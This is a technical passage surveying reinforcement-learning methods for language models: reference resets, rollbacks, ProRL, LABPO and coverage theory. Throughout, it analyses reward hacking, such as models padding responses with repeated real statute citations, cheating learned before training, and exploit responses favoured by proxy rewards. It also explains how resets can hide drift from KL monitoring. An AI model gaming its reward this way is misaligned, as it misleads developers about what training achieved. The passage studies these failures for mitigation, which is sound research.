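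The simplest choice is to return to the base policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Another is to continue from the last policy. The third, *interpolation*, mixes the weights from the start and end of the previous round:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous end.

With η = 0.5, for example, the policy keeps half of the last round's change in weights. The KL penalty in the next round is measured from these interpolated weights, so every round resets the reference without a test to decide whether it should be reset.

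In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the base passed about 200. When Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to the base each round, the gold reward stayed positive even at such high divergences by the fourth round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, the gold reward fell again in the second round, and its mean never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

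The starting point explains this difference better than the reward data do. The runs that continued from the last policy used reward models trained on a sample of the preferences from all rounds so far. Runs that returned to the base used preferences sampled in the same way, and they improved in every round. Runs that used interpolation also improved steadily on average, but they did not catch up with those that restarted from the base, and the seeds with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

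Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the last-policy start to falling entropy. After long training, the policy gives nearly the same answer each time it responds to a given prompt. Even an accurate reward model then helps little, because PPO can reinforce a better answer only if the policy produces it.

Returning to the base discards the policy's weights but keeps the preferences. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The restarted policy then trained against a reward that reflected the earlier failures. Most variants gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

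According to Wolf and colleagues, starting each round from the base policy is the most robust choice but limits what further training could achieve. The policy has to relearn everything in each round's 6,000 steps, so an ability that takes longer to learn can never develop. The experiments don't measure this limitation, since no other starting point did better within four rounds. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might catch up with more rounds, and it did improve with a proxy reward model of 160 million parameters. It is also unknown whether the ranking holds for much larger policies.

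### Recovery without going back

A return may be unnecessary if the bad signal stops, because ordinary training on a correct reward could repair the damage. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, tested this on simulated control tasks:

1. Train an agent normally with PPO and save 23 checkpoints at which it performs well.
2. Continue from each checkpoint, but flip the sign of each advantage with probability p, so that PPO sometimes discourages good actions and encourages bad ones.
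3. Stop the flipping and keep training.

Flipping with probability p multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2p on average. At p = 0.3 the signal keeps 40 percent of its strength, at 0.5 only noise remains, and at 0.7 the average signal points the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues tried all three values on a few checkpoints and found similar recovery behaviour at 0.5 and 0.7.

They sorted the collapses by how much of the earlier peak performance the agent lost. Eleven were mild (below 30 percent), eight were moderate, and four were severe (at least 50 percent). Ordinary PPO recovered quickly from mild collapses. Recovering from severe ones was harder, and the agent sometimes did not recover in the time available.

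Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that cuts the learning rate by 15 percent whenever performance drops sharply. The modified version finished ahead in runs from 13 checkpoints and behind in runs from 10. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. The modified version recovered more efficiently in six of the eight moderate cases, which is suggestive, but the sample is small.

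No run in the experiment returned to its saved checkpoint after the flipping stopped. A rollback would have undone the collapse at once and lost little useful learning, because the agent learned almost nothing useful from the corrupted updates. The results therefore show that a policy can often recover without a rollback, but not that it recovers as quickly as it would with one. The errors were also random, so the agent could not learn to exploit them.

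#### Language models that stay collapsed

GRPO can make recovery impossible, because a prompt gives no reward signal when all its responses score the same. When a policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, 83 percent of groups of eight responses contain at least one success, but fewer than 1 percent do if its success rate falls to 0.1 percent. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a run on questions that require several documents, in which every response eventually broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2. By update 200, every advantage was zero, so the reward could no longer move the policy back.

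*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports another lasting collapse. Agents based on Qwen3, a family of open models, carried out household tasks in a text game and earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed almost only in the extra reward, and GRPO magnified that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. The agents settled into predictable behaviour and stopped completing tasks. In one run, Wang gradually reduced the extra reward to almost nothing, but performance did not recover in the last 30 or so updates. In another, Wang removed the division long after the collapse, and the agent still completed no tasks at any of the next 11 checkpoints. When Wang removed the extra reward before performance began to fall, the final success rate was 40.1 percent, compared with 49.5 percent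 for a run that never used it.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model recovered less after longer training on the wrong reward. The researchers first rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own programs, then switched to real tests for 40 updates. The model recovered to 15.1 percent accuracy on new problems when the switch came after 50 updates on confidence, 12.5 percent when it came after 80, and 12.0 percent when it came after 105. A model trained on real tests from the beginning scored 15.4 percent, but it had about 100 updates on them rather than 40.

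One confidence reward, which measured the gap between the two most likely next words, did no lasting damage. The model reached 14.6 percent after an early switch and 14.2 percent after a late one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also shows repair without returning to earlier weights. Its 7-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat from written examples before reinforcement learning began, but a penalty for detected cheating let the true reward recover and keep rising. Such a penalty can work while the policy still produces some honest solutions to reinforce.

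Prolonged training can also damage a network's ability to learn. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) documents this in PPO agents trained on video games and simulated robots, and finds that the trust region does not prevent it. Restoring earlier weights would recover that ability, while correcting the reward alone would not.

### What a scheduled return throws away

The three-response example shows why the timing of a return matters when the reward stays wrong. Suppose the policy has one weight for each response, equal to the logarithm of its unscaled probability. Averaging the weights from two rounds gives another point on the same path. Moving halfway back to the start from round six lands on round three and raises the true reward from 0.50 to 0.70, but moving halfway back from round three lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50. A schedule makes both moves, while a gate that measures true reward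 would allow only the first.

If developers correct the reward before training resumes, the best starting point depends on how much useful learning the policy has kept. The table shows the true reward after they lower the exploit's proxy reward to 0 and train again with β = 1.

| Restart from | Before the repair | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
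| Round 3 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Round 6 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Round 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In this example, returning to the starting policy helps only from round nine onward, when the true reward has fallen below its initial 0.20. At round six, half of the policy's responses are exploits, but a full restart would still discard more good learning than bad.

The calculation assumes that training can always make a rare response more common. Real policies may stop sampling the better responses, as in Wolf and colleagues' later rounds, so a full return can become worthwhile sooner than the table shows. Returning to round three would be better still, but developers need a trusted score to know that round three was best.

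## ProRL and reference resets: moving the reference policy forward in long training runs

Elastic Reset moves the policy back toward earlier weights. A reference reset can instead leave the policy where it is and move the reference forward, so the KL penalty restarts from zero. NVIDIA used such resets in 2025 to keep a small reasoning model improving through about 16,000 GPU-hours of training. Resets let a policy move further from where it started than a fixed reference would allow, which helps if the reward is right but can hurt if it is wrong.

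### NVIDIA's eight runs

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open model that already wrote out its reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Automatic checks scored the answers. They used a version of GRPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). During training, they monitored the KL divergence, entropy, response length and scores on a validation set drawn from five benchmarks.

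When validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, ProRL did a "hard reset", which replaced the reference policy with a more recent snapshot of the policy being trained and reset the optimizer. ProRL also used these resets to change the data, the reward or other settings.

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training began without the instruction-following tasks | Scores improved, then became unstable and fell |
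| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores kept improving |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated its answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores improved again |
| 8 | Maximum length doubled to about 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

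The team first reset the reference policy after scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply when they extended Run 1 without changing its settings. Other resets came when progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose.

The final model beat the starting model by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming, 25.1 on science, 18.1 on instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting. The starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, so it failed even simple arithmetic puzzles.

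These results show that a long run with resets can keep improving, but they don't show how much the resets contributed. The team tested several other components by removing them, but did not compare a reset with continuing from the same weights or with restarting only the optimizer. Several of the later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses.

The weak penalty makes the reference's role harder to judge. By Lambert's formula, with a β of 0.0001, a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds between two responses by e^10,000, so the penalized optimum lay far beyond anything the runs could reach. ProRL justifies the resets on the grounds that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. But GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the KL term can make up most of the loss while contributing little to the update. The penalty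 did have some effect, since the same β slowed the fall in entropy in a separate test, compared with no penalty. A sudden rise in KL divergence would also have strengthened it. Even so, much of the resets' effect may have come from the fresh optimizer.

#### How far this matches a gated update

Like a gate, NVIDIA's rule used validation scores measured separately from the training reward, but it had no numerical threshold. NVIDIA moved the reference forward when these scores fell or stalled, which is almost the opposite of what a gate does. A gate moves the reference forward after a measured improvement and returns the policy to the reference after a fall.

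The difference depends partly on which checkpoint training resumed from, and *Scaling Up RL* does not specify this. If the team took both the policy and the new reference from before the drop on Codeforces, Run 2 began with a rollback. If it took them from after the drop, the penalty held the policy near weights that had already lost some programming ability, and further training had to recover it.

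Further training can do that when the reward is mostly correct, as in AlphaZero. With a wrong reward, the same rule can make things worse. In the three-response example, true reward first falls in round four, from 0.70 to 0.69. If a developer responded by making the round-four policy the new reference, true reward would fall to 0.61 in the next round. When the model failed to end its responses in Run 3, NVIDIA's team added a penalty for that behaviour rather than relying on resets to correct the reward.

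The five benchmarks in the validation set also appear in the final evaluation, so the team's choices could have favoured them slightly. This effect is probably small because the team intervened so few times, and the final evaluation also includes many benchmarks that the team did not monitor.

### A fixed reference can make the best response rare

The theoretical case for frequent resets comes from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* by Huang and colleagues. It concerns how often a policy still produces the best responses during training. They measure this by *coverage*,

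C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of an optimal response),

which is the number of samples needed, on average, to see an optimal response. Lower is better. If the best response to every prompt has a probability of one in six, C is 6.

Their first theorem describes a failure of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting model with C ≤ 6 on which the following holds. If training eventually brings the policy within ε of the maximum reward and keeps it there from update T onward, then at some earlier update t

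C_t = exp( Θ(1/√ε) ) and T ≥ constant · C_t / (α√ε),

where α is the learning rate, at most 1/5, and Θ hides a constant factor. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. The theorem allows a KL penalty of any strength toward the starting model, or none. It also gives training every advantage, with exact gradients and a separate weight for each response. The average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare.

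A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a good response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and a thousand bad responses with zero reward share the rest. The average reward is 0.617. REINFORCE changes the weight of each response in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward),

which is 0.064 for the best response and 0.142 for the good one. The good response gains more because it is already common. After one update with a learning rate of 1, it has grown from 50 to 53.0 percent, while the best response has shrunk from 16.7 to 16.3 percent. The average reward has nevertheless risen to 0.640.

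In the theorem's construction, the best response keeps getting rarer until training almost stops. The update to that response's weight is proportional to its probability, so a very rare response recovers very slowly. Recovery is even harder in practice, because a policy trained on samples learns nothing from a response it never produces.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model acts too late to prevent this. It adds β · log(π_ref/π) to the reward of each response, which favours responses that have become rarer than under the starting model. But β has to be small, or the policy can't get within ε of the maximum. With β = 0.01, a response must become about 22,000 times rarer before this bonus reaches 0.1.

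#### What resets guarantee

Resets allow a larger β. An exact round always raises the best response's probability by a larger factor than any other response's. In the small example, one exact round with β = 1 raises the best response's probability from 16.7 to 22.5 percent.

Real training only approximates each round, so Huang and colleagues also worked out how much error the guarantee tolerates. Suppose there are T rounds and each ends within a KL divergence of

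1 / ( 64 · C · T² · log(eT) )

of its exact target, where C is the coverage of the starting model. The final policy is then within β · log(2C)/T of the maximum reward. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the final policy is within 0.025 of the maximum, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79 percent of prompts. Each round, however, must end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its target.

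They prove that simplified versions of PPO and other common algorithms can meet this condition. The number of gradient steps then grows roughly as 1/ε³, instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. These complete guarantees cover policies that learn only a linear layer on top of fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. The analysis also treats each response as a single choice, not as a sequence of tokens. Common practice departs further from the theory, since developers often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

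NVIDIA's runs used an extremely weak penalty and few resets, so they don't test the theory, which calls for a strong penalty and many resets.

The theory also assumes that the reward is correct. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the coverage guarantee applies to the exploit, so for most prompts no policy in the sequence would produce it less than half as often as the starting model does. Training with a fixed reference might have made the exploit exponentially rare for a long time, which would have accidentally protected the true reward.

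### Resets against a wrong reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets with an imperfect proxy. Their policies summarized Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model, here with 8 billion parameters, took the place of people. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and they trained the proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained each policy with a variant of GRPO and made its current weights the new reference every 200 gradient steps, without checking whether the policy had improved.

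The table gives the percentage of test posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary supplied with the data.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Training with resets clearly outperformed training with a fixed reference on three of the four models. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed reference. The researchers tuned β for each method, so a badly chosen penalty for the fixed reference is unlikely to explain the gap. For the two Pythia models, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.10 without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them.

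Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether a weakening penalty could replace resets. In round i, they divided β by i but still measured the penalty from the starting model. The algebra of repeated resets implies that, with exact training, this schedule would produce the same policy as resets at the end of every round. On the smaller Pythia model, it beat a constant β but did worse than resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty toward the starting model does not.

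#### Flat optima and accurate reward models

Their explanation is based on *flatness*. An optimum is flat if small changes to the model's weights barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. When the true reward changes gradually, a sharp peak in the proxy is suspicious because similar responses should have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error.

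The paper turns this into a bound. Consider pairs of responses within a distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. Let the true reward differ by at most Lδ over that distance, with Lδ < K. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P,

where P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the reward model is at least 88 percent confident in a preference that should be no stronger than 62 percent. When 10 percent of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A policy that settles in a flat region produces fewer such pairs.

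Measurements from one Pythia 1B run support this explanation, though they show only a correlation. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses all shrank, so the next round began with a more accurate reward.

Most of the fall in the gradient came after the reward had stopped rising, so a developer who resets as soon as progress stalls, as NVIDIA did in some cases, may lose much of this benefit. More steps between resets generally gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. An interval of 400 steps took too much compute, so the researchers settled on 200.

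#### Where resets did not help

Ackermann and colleagues point out several limits of their proof. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Most important, it covers only sharp errors. If the proxy overrates a whole region of responses by about the same amount, the optimum there can be flat and wrong. Favouring flat regions could then encourage reward hacking, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign that the proxy is accurate.

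The "Certainly" error in the arithmetic experiments may be of this kind. Every response containing the word earned full reward, so once the policy had learned to use it, small changes in the rest of the response would not have changed the score.

The results were also weaker on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, resets won 17.4 percent of comparisons against the reference answers, and a fixed penalty won 16.9 percent. The figures were 27.1 and 27.6 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2 and 52.8 percent with 3 billion. The researchers used the win rate to decide when to stop training early. Early stopping may have removed much of the advantage that resets would otherwise have had, although the task and the judge were also different.

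They ran the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with new reward models each time. Resets scored lower than the fixed penalty in two runs (22.3 to 25.1 and 27.1 to 27.6) and higher in the one with the most accurate reward model (42.4 to 38.5). Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that resets help most when the reward is worst. Penalizing large gradients directly, without any reference policy, gave the best average results on AlpacaFarm.

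### Noisy labels and moving averages

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, also tested moving references, but on much smaller models. Networks with about 50,000 parameters were trained on corrupted preference data to choose the best of four candidates. One version fixed the reference after brief pretraining. The other replaced the reference with the current policy after every 5 passes through the data, for 80 passes in total. The scores below are the average probability that the trained policy assigned to the truly best candidate. Random guessing would score 0.25.

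| Corruption of the data | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Flipped preferences | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Noise with frequent extreme values | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Different inputs in training and testing | 0.706 | 0.698 |

The moving reference did better than the fixed one under all three kinds of noise, but very slightly worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. Wang called the flipped preferences adversarial, but they were flipped at a set rate. The comparison therefore mostly concerns random errors, which usually do less harm than errors a policy can learn to trigger.

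Another problem is that the score is calculated from the policy's probabilities relative to the reference, not from the policy's probabilities alone. A reset therefore changes the measurement as well as the training, and the figures do not show directly how often each policy would choose the best candidate.

#### A reference that moves a little at every update

Instead of occasional jumps, Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* uses an exponential moving average of the policy's weights as the reference:

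θ_ref ← a · θ_ref + (1 − a) · θ,

with a slightly below 1. The idea comes from deep Q-learning, which uses a slowly changing copy of a network to provide stable training targets. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 53.9 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. The gains were larger for a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, accuracy rose from 29.7 to 44.1 percent.

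These results come from using a moving reference together with a new way to estimate the KL divergence, so they don't isolate the reference's effect. Two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP, also used moving references, but they penalized the divergence over whole responses. Zhang and Ba penalize it token by token and found that this matters for reasoning and agent tasks.

A moving average postpones drift without limiting it. In the three-response example, every policy has the form π₀ · exp(s·r), where s measures how far training has gone. Let s_ref be the reference's position, and average the logarithms of the unscaled probabilities. If each update reaches its exact optimum, the policy sits at s_ref + 1/β, and the reference then moves forward by

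(1 − a) / β.

With a = 0.99 and β = 1, the reference moves as far every 100 updates as it would in one full reset. It never stops moving, and it moves toward the exploit as steadily as toward the good response. The blended penalty from He and colleagues has a limit because it always keeps some weight on the starting model, while a pure moving average gradually loses that weight.

### The case for keeping the reference fixed

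Verma, by contrast, advises against refreshing the reference because a refreshed reference no longer ties the policy to the base model. Verma recommends keeping the reference fixed and strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

The algebra of repeated resets supports the first part of this argument. A developer who chooses β = 1 for safety and then resets the reference policy ten times loses most of that protection. Resets can also hide the drift from anyone monitoring the usual KL measurement, as the table shows for the three-response example.

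| | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence from the latest reference | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 1.08 | 3.88 |

By round ten, the policy has moved far from the starting model and produces mostly exploits, but its small divergence from the latest reference suggests that training has almost settled. A promotion rule that checks for unusually large KL divergence from the latest reference would therefore miss the problem. Developers can address this part of the objection simply by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model for measurement while a newer reference sets the penalty.

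Some experiments also support the warning. When He and colleagues gave the starting model no weight, some answers lacked an end marker. NVIDIA's model developed a similar fault in Run 3, after a reset, although NVIDIA also added new training data at that point. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF, policies that continued from the previous round did worse than those that restarted from the base model.

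The proposed alternatives also have drawbacks. A stronger fixed penalty protects the policy by preventing it from learning much, as in the three-response example at β = 1. Consistent with this, resets beat a tuned fixed penalty on three of four models in the summarization experiments. Stopping earlier avoids this problem only if someone can tell when to stop, which requires a trusted score. NVIDIA had such scores, but stopping when they first fell would have forfeited all the gains from the later runs.

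Whether a fixed or a moving reference is safer depends on the reward's errors. A moving reference makes more sense when the reward is mostly correct or its errors are random. If the policy can learn to trigger the errors, each reset removes some of the penalty for doing so, and only a score separate from the reward can show when to stop. Where no such score exists, a reasonable compromise is to keep a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, as He and colleagues did.

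### An experiment to separate gated from ungated resets

None of these experiments compares gated with ungated resets under the same reward. NVIDIA's team watched validation scores but had no control run, and Ackermann and colleagues reset on a schedule. Their summarization task would suit a direct comparison, because the gold model provides a true reward at little cost. All runs would share the same starting model, proxy reward and β, with a decision every 200 steps:

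1. **Ungated.** Make the current policy the new reference every time.
2. **Gated.** Make it the new reference only if its gold score has risen by a set threshold. Otherwise, restore the reference's weights and optimizer state, and try again with new samples.
3. **Copied schedule.** Reset and restore at the same steps as a matching gated run, whatever the scores are.

The copied schedule matters because a gate also changes how often resets happen. If runs using the copied schedule did as well as the gated runs, the benefit would come from less frequent resets or from the restarts themselves, not from the scores.

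The comparison must also give each method the same information. A gated run uses gold scores throughout training, so the researchers should score the ungated checkpoints on the same number of prompts and keep the best one. They would then compare the selected policies on prompts that were not used for gating or checkpoint selection. With 1,000 of these prompts per policy and win rates near 70 percent, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need a threshold of about 3.4 percentage points. Gains in early rounds should easily exceed this, but later gains might not.

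The researchers should repeat the experiment with three rewards: the gold reward, the gold reward with random errors, and a proxy with an error that the policy can learn to trigger. With the first two, the gate should add little and may slow training by rejecting small improvements. With the third, the gold reward should rise and then fall in ungated runs, while gated runs should stop near the peak.

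Even then, the gate might not produce a better model than choosing the best ungated checkpoint. In the three-response example, both methods end at 0.70, and the gate saves only the computation that the ungated run spends after its peak. A gated run could do better if the restored policy trains differently on new samples. To test whether repairing the reward model helps further, a fourth group could use the same gate but collect new preference labels and retrain the reward model after each rejection. An ungated group would receive the same number of new labels at fixed intervals.

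## LABPO: retiring a reward and restoring the best checkpoint when validation gains stall

When validation scores stop improving, LABPO (lifecycle-aware backtrackable policy optimization) returns to the best recent checkpoint and continues from there with a different reward. NVIDIA's team instead moved the reference policy forward when scores stalled. Elastic Reset also returns to earlier weights, but it does so on a schedule, whereas LABPO does so only when a measured score stalls. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used LABPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reason through Chinese court cases and predict the outcome.

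### Six extra rewards, one at a time

The model first learns from 2.7 million written examples, and then GRPO trains it further. The *primary reward* uses the same kinds of measures as the final evaluation, such as accuracy, and stays on throughout. LABPO adds one *auxiliary reward* at a time, in a fixed order:

1. The response marks off its reasoning from its answer.
2. The answer follows the required data format.
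3. Citations of statutes have the standard form.
4. The language is formal and neutral.
5. The cited statutes are real.
6. The cited statutes support the conclusion.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, scores the fourth and sixth.

Every 100 updates, LABPO scores the policy on a development set, a collection of held-out cases that it never trains on. Let B_r be the highest score between the activation of the current auxiliary reward and its r-th evaluation, with B₀ as the score at activation. From evaluation H onward, LABPO retires the reward if

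B_r − B_(r−H) < ε.

Hu and colleagues set H to 4 and ε to 0.0005, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. Each auxiliary reward therefore gets at least 400 updates, then stays only while the record rises by at least 0.0005 per 400 updates. Because the rule uses the record and not the latest score, a single bad evaluation can't retire a reward.

When LABPO retires a reward, it restores the weights, optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and update counter from the checkpoint with the highest score since that reward was activated. If several checkpoints tie, it uses the latest. It doesn't restore the setting that selects the auxiliary reward, because that would switch the retired reward back on. Training then moves to the next reward in the list. After the sixth, training continues on the primary reward alone, and a stall in that phase ends the run at its best checkpoint. Otherwise, the run ends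 when the update counter reaches 3,000.

The following scores are invented. An auxiliary reward starts at update 1,200 with a development score of 0.7600.

| Update | Score | Record | Rise in record over four evaluations | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | – | Activate |
| 1,300 | 0.7640 | 0.7640 | – | Keep |
| 1,400 | 0.7625 | 0.7640 | – | Keep |
| 1,500 | 0.7660 | 0.7660 | – | Keep |
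| 1,600 | 0.7655 | 0.7660 | 0.0060 | Keep |
| 1,700 | 0.7662 | 0.7662 | 0.0022 | Keep |
| 1,800 | 0.7640 | 0.7662 | 0.0022 | Keep |
| 1,900 | 0.7630 | 0.7662 | 0.0002 | Retire |

LABPO restores the checkpoint from update 1,700, sets the counter back to 1,700 and activates the next reward with 0.7662 as its starting record. The 200 discarded updates don't count toward the 3,000. LABPO can discard at most 400 updates for each of the six rewards, which in the worst case adds 2,400 updates, or 80 percent, to training. It also needs up to 55 evaluations on the development set.

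LABPO changes the reward after each rollback, so the next attempt differs from the failed one. If an auxiliary reward caused the fault, retiring that reward can remove the fault without anyone having to diagnose it. LABPO never retires the primary reward, so it has no remedy for an error there.

### A threshold for rewards but none for checkpoints

The threshold ε decides only how long a reward stays active. A checkpoint replaces the saved one if its score equals or exceeds the best so far, so the update threshold for the saved policy is zero. In the invented run, the checkpoint from update 1,700 replaced the one from update 1,500 because it scored 0.0002 higher. If the scores contain any measurement error, a threshold of zero does not guarantee that a series of replacements improves the policy.

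The record also tends to be too high, because it is the best of several noisy scores. If the policy has stopped improving and the record is the highest of eight evaluations with independent noise, it overstates the policy's performance by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise on average. LABPO uses this stored score as the starting point for the next reward without re-evaluating the restored checkpoint.

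The next reward therefore has to beat a lucky score within four evaluations. Even a reward that immediately raises performance by half a standard deviation fails to set a new record about 45 percent of the time, and LABPO then retires it. A reward with no effect sets a new record about a third of the time and then usually gets a longer turn, as long as ε is small compared with the noise. Keeping a useless reward mostly wastes computation, but retiring a useful one can lose it permanently, because LABPO never brings back retired rewards.

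Reusing the development set can mislead these decisions, but it doesn't inflate the published results, which come from a separate test set.

### The ablation on ChJGBench

ChJGBench contains 3,462 real criminal, civil and administrative cases. Hu and colleagues removed parts of LABPO and compared the average scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.7667 |
| GRPO on the primary reward | 0.7684 |
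| GRPO on the primary and all six auxiliary rewards at once | 0.7671 |
| LABPO without rollback | 0.7718 |
| LABPO | 0.7786 |

They report one score per version, with no error bars. Another of their experiments gives a rough measure of the noise. They trained five models with the auxiliary rewards in different orders, starting from Qwen3-8B without the supervised stage. The scores ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. If the ablation scores vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.0038.

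By that measure, rollback's contribution of 0.0068 is 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The full method leads the primary reward alone by 2.7 standard errors and all the rewards together by 3.0. A two-sided 5 percent test would require about 2.8, because the noise estimate comes from only five runs. LABPO therefore probably does better than ordinary GRPO on this benchmark, but the evidence for rollback is weak. The three lowest scores in the table are too close together to rank.

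Only about three runs of each version would be enough, by Verma's formula, to confirm a gap of 0.0068 if the standard deviation is 0.0027. Other results also give reason for caution. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO comparison with matched random seeds in which several methods of selecting training data showed no reproducible gain over uniform sampling. The ranking of the methods also changed with the mix of benchmarks.

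Even a reliable gap would have more than one explanation. LABPO without rollback still activates the rewards one at a time, so its lead over the run with all six at once combines the effects of sequencing and retirement. Rollback makes the final model more likely to be a checkpoint that scored well. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they tested the other versions at their best or their last checkpoint. If they used the last, saving the best checkpoint of an ordinary run might recover part of the difference. The full method may also have used up to 80 percent more updates.

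LABPO's gains over the supervised model were larger on two other legal benchmarks, with scores rising from 0.759 to 0.789 on LawBench and from 0.777 to 0.826 on LegalBench. Those tests didn't include ordinary GRPO or a version of LABPO without rollback, so they support the reinforcement learning stage as a whole but don't isolate the effect of rollback.

### Citing the same statute again and again

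The clearest evidence for retirement comes from a separate test of the fifth auxiliary reward, the share of citations in the reasoning that refer to real statutes. A response with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.5. If the model repeats one of the real citations six more times, eight of ten citations are real and the score rises to 0.8, even though both invented ones remain.

Hu and colleagues trained one model with this reward always on and another under LABPO, with no other auxiliary reward for either. The statute score below measures how well each model applies the right statutes.

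| | Before | Always on | LABPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Statute score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

With the reward always on, the model learned to repeat real citations. This hardly changed the statute score, so a rule triggered by falling performance would not have reacted. LABPO reacts to a stall, which suits it to reward hacking that wastes training without visibly hurting performance. It limited the repetition, but its model still cited about a third more statutes than before.

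The test doesn't show that the development score was a good basis for deciding when to retire the reward. Switching the reward off after a fixed number of updates might have worked as well, but Hu and colleagues did not try this. In this case, a simple change to the reward, counting each distinct statute once, would also have removed the benefit of repetition.

LABPO would also miss any reward hacking that raises the development score. On ChJGBench, judge models score three of the eleven task types, and these make up about 47 percent of the average because Hu and colleagues weight the three areas of law equally. If the development score has a similar make-up, wording that inflates a judge model's score could raise both an auxiliary reward and the development score meant to check it.

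### Comparing a new reward with no change

LABPO evaluates each new reward against a past score. After it replaced the fifth auxiliary reward with the sixth, the development score rose again and passed its earlier peak. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the fifth reward had stopped being useful. But the primary reward was still active, and the policy might have improved just as much without any auxiliary reward.

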